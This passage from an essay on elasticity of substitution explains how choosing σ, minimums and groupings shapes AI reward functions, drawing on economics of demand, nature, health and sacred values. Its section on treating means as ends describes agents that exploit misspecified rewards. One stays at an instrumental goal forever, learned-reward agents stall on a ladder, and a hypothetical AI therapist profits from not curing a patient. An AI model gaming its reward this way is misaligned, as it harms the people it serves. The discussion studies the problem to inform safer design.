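The European figures come from *Sticker Shocks* (Hobijn and Nechio, 2019), which used changes in value-added tax. Governments rarely change tax rates because demand for a product has shifted, so tax changes avoid the advertising problem in the coffee example. When the tax on a category rises, sellers can raise their prices or absorb the cost. The more readily buyers switch to other goods, the more sellers have to absorb. Hobijn and Nechio found that between 40 and 70 per cent of a tax change reached prices in the long run, depending on how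 broadly they drew the categories. From this they derived the σ of 3 for 74 categories and 1 for ten.

For their American estimate, Comin and colleagues used 60,925 quarterly records of household spending. To keep local fashions from distorting the result, they predicted each region's prices from prices in the rest of the country. Their estimates ranged from 0.20 to 0.33, depending on what else they controlled for. At σ = 0.26, if the price of manufactured goods halves relative to services, the quantity people buy relative to services rises by only 20 per cent, and their relative spending on manufactured goods falls by 40 per cent. If an agent made factories vastly more productive, people would soon value further factory output very little compared with better care or schooling.

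The housing estimate is from *Housing Over Time and Over the Life Cycle*, which fitted a model of saving and moving house to a panel of American families. *Housing Demand, Cost-of-Living Inequality, and the Affordability Crisis* (Albouy, Ehrlich and Liu, 2016) also found that housing demand responds less than proportionally to price and income.

Leisure also has a price: the wage a person gives up by not working. As a rough illustration, suppose that over a century real wages rise fivefold and the working week falls from 60 hours to 40, out of 112 waking hours. Free time then rises from 52 hours to 72, and consumption rises by a factor of 3.33 if people spend all they earn and have no other income. The ratio of consumption to free time rises by a factor of 2.41, while free time becomes five times as expensive, so σ is ln 2.41/ln 5, or 0.55. If people want relatively more free time because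 they are richer, the true σ is higher. Karim's σ of 0.8 in the textbook example is not far from this estimate.

Some of the fall in σ may come from how it is estimated. Trade economists have long found lower elasticities in national totals than in detailed product data. Part of that gap could arise because a regression on totals assumes a single elasticity for industries that differ widely. The barcode results would be harder to explain this way, since they come from comparing closer and more distant rivals within each product group.

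### Means and ends

Kelvin Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966) gives a simple explanation for this pattern. In Lancaster's theory, people want goods for their characteristics, such as the nourishment and taste of a meal, rather than for their own sake. If a slice of one loaf supplies 100 calories and a slice of another supplies 80, someone who eats bread only for the calories will swap four slices of the first for five of the second, however much of each is in the kitchen. The loaves are perfect substitutes for this person because both supply the only characteristic the person wants from bread. But the same person may be unwilling to give up all food for any amount of water or warmth.

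Broad categories share less of their purpose than brands do, so fewer swaps between them serve people's ends equally well. The effect of a price rise also depends on whether it applies to one brand or a whole category. Suppose σ is 4 between brands of breakfast cereal, one brand has a fifth of sales, and total cereal purchases fall by 0.5 per cent when all brands raise their prices by 1 per cent. If only that brand raises its price by 1 per cent, its sales fall by 4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 3.3 per cent, mostly because buyers move to other brands. If every brand raises its price by 1 per cent, buyers have no new reason to switch brands, and each brand's sales fall by 0.5 per cent.

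An agent that took its elasticity from the wrong level could do serious damage. At σ = 3, a typical value for narrow categories, 141 units of one good and none of the other are worth as much as 50 units of each. That is sensible for two brands of coffee, but for food and housing it would justify leaving people homeless in return for about 2.8 times as much food. A reward that gave brands of coffee a σ of 0.5 would waste resources on keeping every brand in stock. A designer therefore has to decide which ends the goods in a reward function stand for before looking up an elasticity. The broad categories in the table are the nearest guide, although food and housing are themselves means to several ends.

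A more basic danger is that the agent treats the means as valuable in themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but one that had only watched her shop might serve more vegetables.

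The environment has three states. An agent in the common state earns nothing and usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. It then reaches the instrumental goal, where it loses one point. From there it can move to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward M and is sent back to the common state. The agent can also stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely.

Suppose M is 100 and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the common state at each step. An agent that always moves on earns 0.97 points per step on average. Now suppose the reward function mistakenly gives 5 points for being at the instrumental goal, because people value getting there. Moving on then appears to earn 1.03 points per step, while staying appears to earn 5. The agent therefore stays forever and actually loses a point at every step, the worst possible result.

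Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment even a slight mixture of the two kinds of value has this effect, if M is large enough and the wait is long enough. They also show that the mixture can arise from a common method of learning rewards, which assumes that people choose between short sequences of events only for the rewards within them. If people also consider what each sequence leads to, as they do when they choose vegetables or a durable car, the method assigns the value of the end to the means.

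Their proof that the agent ends up with the worst result applies only to this small environment, and they say their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real cases. They expect similar trouble wherever the states people really want are hard to revisit and the steps towards them are easy to repeat. In earlier experiments with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with learned rewards climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a short time, and would lose that source of reward if it cured the patient.

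People buy nearly everything as a means to something else, so a reward function fitted to their purchases would be full of instrumental goals. Lowering σ would not solve this. If the reward function treated vegetables and health as complements, the agent could no longer neglect Alice's health, but it would also have to keep giving her vegetables after finding a better way to keep her well.

### Small price changes, missing zeros and unequal budgets

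For a strong optimiser, the most important question is whether σ is above or below 1, and prices usually move too little to settle it. If one good becomes 20 per cent more expensive relative to another, buyers with σ = 0.9 and σ = 1.1 end up with quantity ratios less than 4 per cent apart. The European estimate for ten broad categories is 1, so the true value could easily be on either side. The American estimate of 0.26 for three categories is far enough below 1 to be more informative, but it is also based on people who already have some of everything.

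Purchases close to zero are rarer still, at least for the goods people need most. Surveys of American households include hardly anyone with a home but no food. For less important goods, zeros are common but hard to interpret. A CES buyer buys some of every good at any price, as *On the Optimality of Mental Accounting* notes, so a household that buys no train tickets contradicts the model. The household may have no use for trains, or none may run nearby, and spending data can't show which. Extending a fitted CES curve to the complete loss of a good is therefore guesswork. Laboratory choice tasks can at least offer people more extreme choices.

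Households also differ more than an average suggests. *Correlated Random Coefficient Distributions in Linear Panel Models* (2026) estimated how calorie intake changes when households spend more. Some bought more calories, others mostly bought better and more varied food, and some took in fewer calories. *Distributional Effects in Censored Quantile Regressions with Endogeneity and Heteroskedasticity* (2026) found a similar spread for travel fares. As total spending rose, households in the middle of the range for fare spending substantially cut the share of their budget that went to fares, while those who spent the most or the least on fares changed it much less. These studies measure responses to spending, not σ, but a reward function based on the average household would fit many of these households badly.

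Market totals also weight people by their spending, so someone with ten times the budget has about ten times the influence on an estimate from national sales. Few people would choose that rule for weighing preferences. In the American household data, it made little difference: when Comin and colleagues weighted households by spending instead of by population, their main estimate of σ moved only from 0.26 to 0.28. The effect could be much larger for a good like health care, which poor people may need badly but buy little of because they cannot pay.

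## Goods without prices: health, freedom, nature and relationships

A stable climate and close friendships have no market price, so economists cannot observe how buyers respond when the price rises. They have to ask people what they would pay, give them hypothetical choices, or draw inferences from government spending. The resulting estimates of σ vary more than those from market demand, and for nature some are above 1 and others below.

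### Nature against manufactured goods

Economists have long argued about how far machines, buildings and know-how can make up for lost forests and fisheries. Supporters of weak sustainability think a society may run down its natural capital if it builds up enough other capital. Supporters of strong sustainability reply that some natural capital has no adequate replacement, so each generation has to preserve it. The two sides disagree partly about technology, such as whether anything could replace pollinating insects, and partly about preferences, since people may object to a replacement even if it works.

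Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, showed how much the choice of σ matters for climate policy. They started from DICE, an economic model of climate change that, like others at the time, assumed a dollar's worth of goods could make up for a dollar's worth of any climate damage. They then used a CES formula to combine material consumption and environmental goods into utility, with environmental goods making up 10 per cent of today's total value and σ set at 0.5.

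Both versions of the model had the same initial estimate of damage, about 2 per cent of GDP at 2.5°C of warming, and the same high discount rate, which gives little weight to future harm. With perfect substitutes, the best policy let carbon dioxide pass 600 parts per million by 2100 and warming eventually exceed 3.5°C. With σ = 0.5, the best policy kept carbon dioxide at about 450 parts per million in 2100, and warming only slightly exceeded 2°C. With σ = 1, the difference almost disappeared.

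This happens because the value of a unit of nature, measured in manufactured goods, rises each year by about

(1/σ) × (growth rate of goods − growth rate of nature)

At σ = 1, the rise in nature's value per unit exactly offsets its growing scarcity, so nature keeps its 10 per cent share of total value. Below 1, the share grows as nature becomes scarcer. Sterner and Persson compare this with food. If farming accounts for 24 per cent of the world economy, losing 1 per cent of farm output costs about 0.24 per cent of GDP, but losing all of it would cost far more than 24 per cent.

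Sterner and Persson assumed the value of 0.5 and acknowledge that σ is hard to estimate for such broad categories. They also argue that if some natural services are easy to replace and others are not, the right overall σ is lower than the average, because the services that are hard to replace take up a growing share of total value.

### Inferring σ from willingness to pay

People can't choose how much clean air to have, because everyone in a town breathes the same air. But they can say what they would pay for slightly cleaner air. Suppose someone has an income of Y to spend on ordinary goods and shares an amount E of a public good with everyone else. Under CES preferences, the most this person would pay for one more small unit of E is the marginal rate of substitution:

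w = (a_E/a_Y) × (Y/E)^(1/σ)

If two people have the same E but one has a 1 per cent higher income, that person's w is 1/σ per cent higher. Economists call 1/σ the income elasticity of willingness to pay. Udo Ebert set out this relation for CES preferences in 2003. For example, if a household would pay €150 a year to protect the local forest and a neighbour with half the income would pay €100, the income elasticity is ln 1.5/ln 2, or 0.58, and σ is 1.7.

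If rich people would pay hardly more for nature than poor people would, substitutability (σ) is high, because having more of other goods has barely raised the value rich people put on nature.

*Limits to substitution between ecosystem services and manufactured goods* (Drupp, 2016) collected 18 valuation studies and found income elasticities from 0.14 to 1.16, which correspond to σ from 7.1 down to 0.86. The average income elasticity gives a σ of 2.3. Nearly all the estimates of σ were above 1, but nearly all climate modellers who had allowed for limited substitution had chosen values below 1. The lowest estimate of σ, for air quality in Italy, came from people's actual behaviour, while studies that asked people directly about air quality gave a σ between 3 and 5.

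*Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger analysis, using 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 396 surveys. It found an income elasticity of 0.59, which implies a σ of 1.7 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.2). The estimate depends on some debatable choices. An earlier version, *Limited Substitutability, Relative Price Changes and the Uplifting of Public Natural Capital*, gave an elasticity of about 0.8 (σ = 1.25). Leaving out most of the statistical controls gives 0.38 (σ = 2.6). Among the quarter of observations with the highest incomes, the elasticity was 1.9, with a wide margin of error, which puts σ close to Sterner and Persson's 0.5.

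Even a σ of 1.7 makes a practical difference. The World Bank values the non-timber benefits of forests as if people's willingness to pay for them would stay the same for a century. Drupp and colleagues calculate that allowing for rising incomes and shrinking forests would increase this value by 40 per cent, or by about 280 per cent if σ were 0.5.

These surveys were mostly about small improvements, such as a cleaner river or a larger reserve, so, like shopping data, they provide little evidence about complete losses. The calculation also compares people in different countries who were valuing different things, and assumes they all have the same CES preferences.

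### Trees or money

Drupp, Meya and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences*, tried to measure σ for each person directly. They gave over 2,000 Germans 30 tasks each, dividing a budget between income and donations to plant forest trees. The relative price of trees varied about tenfold between tasks, so a participant who cared only about getting the most for the money would choose all trees in some tasks and all income in others. Some participants made hypothetical choices. For the others, the researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision.

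The median σ among the 1,428 participants in the main analysis was about 0.4, far below the estimates from willingness to pay. Fewer than a quarter had a σ above 1, and the middle half ranged from 0.08 to 0.84. Real and hypothetical choices gave similar results. The median is about the same in a revised version, *Heterogeneous complementarity preferences and the value of nature* (Drupp, Meya and colleagues, 2026).

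However, the experiment may have measured something other than the value of forests. Participants divided additional trees and additional euros, so choosing zero trees would have left Germany's existing forests intact. Any smooth preference over all of a person's income and all of Germany's forests is nearly linear for changes this small, so people with such preferences would have put nearly everything into whichever option offered them more value. Most people mixed the two, perhaps because they wanted to give something and keep something. The researchers adapted the design from experiments on sharing money with strangers, where people often do the same. They excluded 394 participants for inconsistent choices, and note that random choices may make goods look more complementary than they are.

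The disagreement about σ matters more the further the economy grows. Suppose material consumption increases tenfold while nature stays the same, and nature starts with 10 per cent of total value, as in Sterner and Persson's model:

| σ | Basis for this value | Nature's later share of total value |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Usual assumption in older climate models | 1% |
| 1.7 | Surveys of willingness to pay | 4% |
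| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 10% |
| 0.5 | Sterner and Persson's assumption | 53% |
| 0.4 | Median in the German experiment | 78% |

An agent that could make people ten times richer would treat nature as either a minor concern or people's main concern, depending on which study its designer trusted.

Averaging people's elasticities would also undervalue nature when it is scarce. Suppose there are four units of goods for each unit of nature and two people give both equal weight, one with σ = 2 and the other with σ = 0.5. The first would give up 2 units of goods for another unit of nature and the second would give up 16, an average of 9. Someone whose 1/σ was the average of theirs would give up only 5.7. Drupp, Meya and colleagues prove that, in general, the more people differ in 1/σ around a given average, the higher their average willingness to pay, unless goods and nature are equally plentiful.

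### Longer lives or more consumption

Americans spent 5.2 per cent of their resources on health in 1950 and 15.4 per cent in 2000. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, argue that people with ordinary preferences should want to spend a larger share on health as they grow richer. A third car adds little for someone who already has two, but an extra year of life gives them more time to enjoy everything they have.

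In their simplest model, lifetime utility is life expectancy multiplied by the utility of one year, which is

u(c) = b + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here c is consumption per year, γ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as c rises, and b sets the value of being alive, with death counted as zero. The best ratio of health spending to consumption equals the percentage by which 1 per cent more health spending lengthens life, divided by the percentage by which 1 per cent more consumption raises u.

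To see how the share grows, set γ = 2 and b = 3, and suppose that 1 per cent more health spending always lengthens life by 0.1 per cent:

| Consumption per year | Utility of a year | Value of an extra year of life, in years of consumption | Best share of spending on health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 17% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 33% |

With γ = 2, the elasticity of substitution between length of life and yearly consumption is exactly 0.5 for any b. With γ = 1, it is also below 1, as long as life is worth living.

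Hall and Jones used estimates of how much health spending lowers death rates to calculate that the best share for the United States to spend on health would probably exceed 30 per cent by the middle of this century. The actual share has not risen that fast. The American Medical Association reports that health care took 18.0 per cent of GDP in 2024, about the same as over the previous decade. *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*, from the budget-policy group CRFB, quotes official projections of 20.6 per cent in 2034. These figures don't refute a calculation of what people ought to spend, but they weaken the argument that the historical rise shows people acting on such preferences.

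The model also relies on assumptions that are hard to test. Hall and Jones assume that medical progress and extra spending together caused two-thirds of the fall in death rates from causes other than accidents and homicides. In the full model, they also assume that illness does not change the value of extra consumption, though they say it could lower or raise that value, since a sick person may get less from most purchases but more from a personal assistant.

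### Surveys about the aspects of a good life

Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and their colleagues have studied goods such as freedom and family relationships by asking people to choose between descriptions of lives. In one question from a 2012 study, participants compared a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night with one that paid $140,000 and allowed 6 hours. They said which job they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. The two answers usually agreed, but some people chose the option they expected to make them less happy, partly for a sense of purpose, control over their lives or their family's happiness.

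For *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Nichole Szembrot compiled 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics. They had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of options that offered more of some aspects or of others, and used the choices to estimate the relative value of a small improvement in each aspect. Aspects related to family, health, security, freedom and living by one's values ranked high, alongside happiness and life satisfaction. A reward function that measured only happiness would therefore leave out several things that people say they would choose for their own sake.

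These estimates are exchange rates near people's present circumstances. They don't show how quickly the rates would change if someone began to lose freedom or friendships, so we can't calculate σ from them. Benjamin and his colleagues propose using the estimates as weights to track small changes in well-being, a task that suits a linear sum. A survey could estimate σ by offering the same choices to people at different starting levels, but it would also need a scale on which going from 20 to 30 points of freedom has a definite meaning.

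### The price of a year of life in the Human Development Index

The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by a combination of health, education and income. Until 2009 it was a plain average of three scores, so a country could make up for poor health with enough income. In 2010 the United Nations switched to the geometric mean, the Cobb-Douglas case, so that a low score in one area would count for more.

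Martin Ravallion objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) that the new formula put a very low price on life in poor countries. The 2010 index scored life expectancy L by its distance above 20 years, and income Y by the logarithm of its ratio to $163 a year, the lowest figure on record. The income that makes up for losing one year of life expectancy is then

Y × ln(Y/163) / (L − 20)

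In Zimbabwe, where annual income was $176 and life expectancy was 47 years, the new formula values an extra year of life expectancy at about 50 cents a year. Ravallion found that the value was almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Under the old formula, an extra year had been worth about a tenth of annual income in all but the richest countries, or about $18 in Zimbabwe.

The new price was so low because Zimbabwe's income was just above the $163 that counted as zero. Another $14 a year per person would have doubled its income score and raised the index by 26 per cent. Life expectancy would have had to rise from 47 to 74 to have the same effect. So a government or an AI agent that maximised the index in Zimbabwe would have neglected clinics for very small gains in income. The geometric mean gave priority to the good with the lowest score, as designed, but Zimbabwe's income score was low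 because of where the statisticians had set zero.

### Paying to keep a good and accepting money to lose it

People usually demand much more money to give up a good than they would pay to get it. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed the studies in 2002 and found that the amount people would accept averaged about seven times what they would pay. The ratio was higher for goods that people don't ordinarily buy and sell.

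Michael Hanemann argued in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1991) that a gap of this kind can follow from ordinary preferences when a good has few substitutes. Take the earlier example of someone with 50 units of each of two equally weighted goods, and suppose that one of them is nature and half of it is at stake:

| σ | Most they would pay to prevent the loss | Least they would accept to permit it |
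|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 33.6 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.5 or below | 25 | No amount |

People can't pay more than they have, but there is no limit to the compensation they might require. In this example, willingness to pay doesn't depend on σ, so a survey that measured only willingness to pay could not distinguish a person who would accept a modest sum from one who would refuse any sum.

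In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave a different explanation, loss aversion, which means that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. In one of their experiments, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or some money, so the difference must come from one group seeing the mug as already theirs. Low substitutability cannot explain the difference, because anyone could buy a similar mug in a shop.

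Jason Shogren and colleagues tested both accounts in 1994 with repeated auctions. The gap closed for chocolate bars and mugs but persisted for a reduced risk of food poisoning, as Hanemann's account predicts for a good with poor substitutes. Substitutability probably explains part of the gap for health and nature, but it doesn't easily account for a ratio of seven. At σ = 1.7, the person in the table would accept 1.4 times what they would pay when half of the nature is at stake, and 4.4 times when all of it is. Either σ is much lower than the surveys of willingness to pay imply, or loss aversion explains much of the gap.

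If the explanation is a low σ, a designer can put it directly into a reward function that uses a CES formula. Loss aversion doesn't fit that formula because it makes the exchange rate depend on what people regard as theirs, and a designer may doubt whether an agent should copy it. But an agent that is about to take something from people should not rely on estimates of what they would have paid to get it.

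### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people say no amount of money would make them accept the loss of a species or a holy place. Psychologists call such values protected or sacred. This refusal is stricter than treating a good as essential, because it rules out even a small loss.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a sick boy and keeping $1 million for the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of the administrator for taking a long time to decide, even if he saved the boy. When the choice was between the lives of two children, they thought better of him for taking his time. So people objected to his even considering a price for the boy's life.

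Jeremy Ginges and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern among Israelis and Palestinians who treated an issue such as land or refugees as sacred. Adding money to a proposed peace deal increased their opposition, while adding a symbolic concession by the other side reduced it. A reward function that rises with every good can't reproduce this response to money, because an extra payment would never make an offer worse.

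These refusals are often less absolute than they sound. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) found that people frequently gave way when they thought of counterexamples or when the harm was small or unlikely. Tetlock also observes that people accept trade-offs involving sacred values if someone describes them in less offensive terms. Limited budgets force such trades anyway. Hall and Jones estimate that in 2000 the United States could have saved the life of one more forty-year-old for about $1.9 million in medical spending, but it spent the money on other things. An agent that took every declared refusal literally could hardly act, since almost any project slightly endangers someone's life. Having the agent avoid offering money for what people hold sacred would restrict it less. The next section covers another option, rules that give one good strict priority over others.

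### Incommensurable values

Some philosophers deny that there is always a fact about how much of one value makes up for another. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. A common example is the choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. But someone who can't rank the two careers may still be unable to rank them after the raise.

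Raz also thinks that refusing to price certain goods is part of what it takes to have them. In his view, someone who would consider selling a friendship has misunderstood what friendship is. Ruth Chang replies that this doesn't show that friendship and money can't be compared, since people who refuse the money may think friendship is much better. For hard cases like the two careers, Chang proposes that the options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. John Broome prefers to say that "better than" is vague, so it may be indeterminate which career is better.

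On any of these views, a single reward function misrepresents hard choices, because it gives each option one number and so treats any two options as either equal or one better than the other. Debreu's and Wakker's theorems about additive utility assume complete preferences, which rank every pair of options in this way, so they do not apply to people whose preferences leave some pairs unranked.

Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that utility theory can do without completeness. One can represent a person who can't rank every pair of options with several utility functions, and count an option as better only if all of them give it higher utility. Suppose an agent uses CES functions with σ = 0.5 and σ = 2, and faces the earlier choice between 50 units each of two goods and 250 units of the first alone. The balanced plan is better under the first function and the lopsided plan is better under the second,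 so the agent cannot rank them. Increasing the balanced plan to 51 units of each doesn't change this, just as the raise didn't settle the choice of career.

Such an agent must still choose between options it cannot rank. If it treats them as interchangeable, it might swap 51 units of each good for the lopsided plan, then swap that for 50 of each, which both functions rank below the original 51. It could avoid this by remembering what it has given up, or by asking the people affected before making a choice its functions cannot settle.

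### Preferences as a stand-in for values

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise incommensurability as one of several objections to what they call the preferentist approach. This approach holds that a utility or reward function can represent what people want and that an aligned AI system should maximise it. They argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values, and that a theory of how to maximise utility cannot be used to judge which preferences are acceptable. They would instead align each system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have everyone affected negotiate those standards.

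In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They report that most take the preferentist approach, relying on preferences without ever defining values. They warn that this can reduce complex, culturally dependent ideas to choices between two options.

Lowering σ does not answer these critics. With a low σ, a CES function treats freedom and income as poor substitutes, but it still combines them into one number, and it cannot represent whether a preference is cruel or unexamined. But an agent with limited time or money has to give up some of one good for another, whether or not anyone has written down a rate. A negotiated standard for a medical AI assistant might forbid it to trade away patients' consent, but the standard would still have to specify how much of a nurse's time a small reduction in pain is worth.

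## Minimum needs, upper limits and groups of goods

A rule that forbids a medical assistant to trade away patients' consent doesn't fit a CES function, because for any σ above zero, enough of one good can make up for a small loss of another. CES functions also give a hungry person the same σ as a well-fed one, and they can't represent having too much of a good. Economists and AI researchers have formulas without these faults, but these formulas need extra numbers, such as a minimum or a target, which a designer can also get wrong.

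### Subtracting a minimum first

Stone-Geary utility subtracts a minimum m from the amount of each good and then applies the Cobb-Douglas formula:

U = (x₁ − m₁)^a₁ × (x₂ − m₂)^a₂ × … × (x_n − m_n)^a_n

A buyer with this utility pays for all the minimums first and divides the rest of the budget in fixed shares. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) derives this by maximising the logarithm of U. An extra unit of money spent on good i adds a_i/(p_i(x_i − m_i)) to the logarithm, and at the best combination this has to be equal for all goods. Spending above the minimum is therefore proportional to the weights. Since the weights add up to one,

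p_i x_i = p_i m_i + a_i(M − p₁m₁ − … − p_n m_n)

where M is the budget. This is Richard Stone's linear expenditure system.

Suppose a household needs at least 20 units of food. Food has a weight of 0.2, everything else has a weight of 0.8 and no minimum, and both cost 1 per unit:

| Budget | Food bought | Share of budget spent on food | σ between food and everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21 | 84% | 0.24 |
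| 50 | 26 | 52% | 0.38 |
| 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 216 | 22% | 0.93 |

The last column uses a formula from *Subsistence and substitutability in consumer preferences* (Baumgärtner, Drupp and Quaas, 2013), which here reduces to σ = 1 − 0.8 × 20/x, where x is the amount of food. This is the σ that someone would measure without knowing about the minimum. If the price of food rises by 10 per cent, the household with a budget of 25 buys 2 per cent less food and the household with a budget of 1,000 buys 8 per cent less, because households cut back only on food above the minimum.

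Baumgärtner and colleagues also combine a minimum with other values of σ. Above the minimum, utility is

U = (a(x − m)^ρ + (1 − a)y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where y is the amount of everything else. At or below the minimum, the person wants only more food. They prove that σ at the chosen combination rises with income and approaches the ordinary CES value, 1/(1 − ρ), only as income grows without limit. With ρ = 0.5, that value is 2. The household in the example would then have a σ below 1 at any budget under 320 and above 1 at any larger budget. Food is essential to it either way, because no amount of other goods makes up for having 20 units or less. But with ρ = 0.5, enough of the other goods would make up for a fall to any level above 20.

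Data from rich countries show little sign that σ rises with income. American households below the median income had about the same σ between broad categories as those above it. In the surveys about nature, the observations with the highest incomes implied a lower σ than the rest. But probably few of these people were close to a minimum, so the formula may still describe people who are.

An error in the minimum does the most harm to the people the minimum is supposed to protect. Suppose a household needs 25 units of food and has a budget of 26, but the designer sets the minimum at 20. The agent buys 21.2 units of food and spends 4.8 on other things, so the household goes short although it could have afforded enough. With a budget of 100, the same error gives it 36 units instead of 40. If the minimum is too high, the agent puts too many resources into any good that seems to be just above its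 minimum. The Human Development Index had this problem with income in Zimbabwe.

The same minimum may not suit everyone. In *New Demand Economics* (2025), the amount of a basic good that a household is committed to buying can depend on the household's education.

The Stone-Geary formula fails when the budget can't cover the minimums, because it then contains negative amounts. Giving food priority solves this when only food has a minimum, but it doesn't settle how to help people who lack both food and medicine. *What Drives Energy Use?* (2026) uses a soft requirement instead of a hard limit. The problem can also arise over time. Baumgärtner, Drupp and Quaas (2015), in *Subsistence, Substitutability and Sustainability in Consumption*, consider a minimum need for what nature provides and find that no optimal plan may meet it forever. If the natural stock starts too small, people eventually fall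 below the minimum under any long plan.

### Putting similar goods in groups

Nested CES puts one CES function inside another, so that bread and vegetables can have a different σ from bread and safety. For example, a designer could first combine bread b and vegetables v into an amount of food F, and then combine food with home safety s:

F = (½b^r + ½v^r)^(1/r)

U = (½F^ρ + ½s^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1/(1 − r) between bread and vegetables and 1/(1 − ρ) between food as a whole and safety. Economists group inputs to production in the same way. For example, *Factor-Biased Efficiency Gains from Exporting* (2024) combines skilled and unskilled workers into a quantity of labour and then combines labour with capital and materials.

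Suppose σ is 4 inside the food group and 0.5 between food and safety. Bread and vegetables cost 1 per unit, safety costs 2, and the budget is 100. The agent buys 25 units of each good. If vegetables then double in price, it replaces most of them with bread and barely changes how much safety it buys. If safety doubles in price instead, the agent buys less of it, but its spending on safety rises from 50 to 58.6.

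Suppose another designer groups vegetables and safety as "health", with a σ of 4 between them and a σ of 0.5 between health and bread. This designer chooses the weights so that the agent still buys 25 units of each good at the original prices. The last column of the table shows utility under the first designer's function, which we assume represents people's real preferences.

| Situation | Bread | Vegetables | Safety | People's utility |
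|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prices, either grouping | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Vegetables double in price, correct groups | 46.6 | 2.9 | 23.8 | 22.7 |
| Safety doubles in price, correct groups | 20.7 | 20.7 | 14.6 | 17.2 |
| Safety doubles in price, wrong groups | 22.4 | 62.1 | 3.9 | 7.1 |

If the goods are grouped wrongly, the agent gives up most of the household's safety and spends the money on vegetables. Both designers used the same two elasticities, and their agents were indistinguishable until the price changed.

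*Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) studies a related model of how often people choose each option. It reports that researchers usually choose groups from what they know about the goods, and that wrong groups bias conclusions about which goods replace each other. It proposes a way to find the groups from data. In an ordinary model without groups, adding a third option doesn't change how often people choose one option relative to another. A proposed grouping implies where this rule should hold and where it may fail, so researchers can look for the grouping that best fits the failures they observe. This requires choices from many different menus, which an agent's designer may not have.

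Some goods belong in more than one group. A shared meal provides both nourishment and company, but a simple nested function has to put it in one group. A person could, without being inconsistent, treat the meal as a close substitute for a sandwich on some days and for a phone call on others.

A single formula can also include both minimum needs and groups of goods. Heien and Brown (1972), in *The S-Branch Utility Tree*, applied such a formula to American spending on food. Their formula allows some pairs of foods to be complements, which Stone's system rules out, and they report that using Stone's system on these data could have been a mistake. Blackorby, Russell and Boyce (1978), in *Estimation of Demand Systems Generated by the Gorman Polar Form*, tested the formula against a more general one and rejected it, along with all its special cases. This gives a designer reason not to treat any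 of these formulas as a true description of people's preferences, although a statistical rejection doesn't show how large the errors are.

### Strict priority and thresholds

Under a strict priority rule, or lexicographic order, an agent compares outcomes by the most important good alone and considers the second good only to break ties. No two different combinations of goods are equally good, so there are no indifference curves and σ is undefined. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents learning algorithms for agents of this kind and proves that they converge to policies that are optimal in this sense. One of the uses it tests is safety, where the agent pursues its task only as far as it can without doing worse on the safety objective.

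The usual objection is that such an agent may spend everything on a trivial gain in the first good. Suppose safety costs 2 per unit, everything else costs 1, and the budget is 100. An agent that puts safety first buys 50 units of it and nothing else, the same corner solution a linear agent reaches if it weights safety heavily enough. Ties in the first good are also rare when an agent estimates quantities from data. A self-driving car that puts safety first will take a route that is three hours longer if it estimates that the crash risk is 0.0001 percentage points lower.

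A threshold makes the rule less extreme. As Pihlakas recounts in the November 2025 version of *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, which no longer lists Pyykkö as an author, Vamplew and colleagues proposed in 2021 that an agent should first bring its safety objectives up to set levels, and only then maximise performance. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the formula for a learning agent, which replaces the value Q of each action on an objective with

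min(τ, Q)

where τ is the threshold. All actions that reach the threshold then tie, and the next objective decides between them.

With a threshold of 30 units of safety, the agent in the example buys 30 units of safety and 40 of everything else. But the original objection applies again when safety becomes expensive. At a price of 3.3, the agent buys 30 units of safety and only one unit of everything else, although buying 29 units of safety would have left it with 4.3 units of everything else. At a price of 4, it can't reach the threshold and buys only safety. The agent also gives no value to safety beyond the threshold, so it would choose 30 units of safety and 41 of everything else over 60 units of safety and 40 of everything else.

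In Smith and colleagues' tests, described earlier, a threshold rule did far better than a soft minimum rule at keeping a box movable, but worse at carrying bottles.

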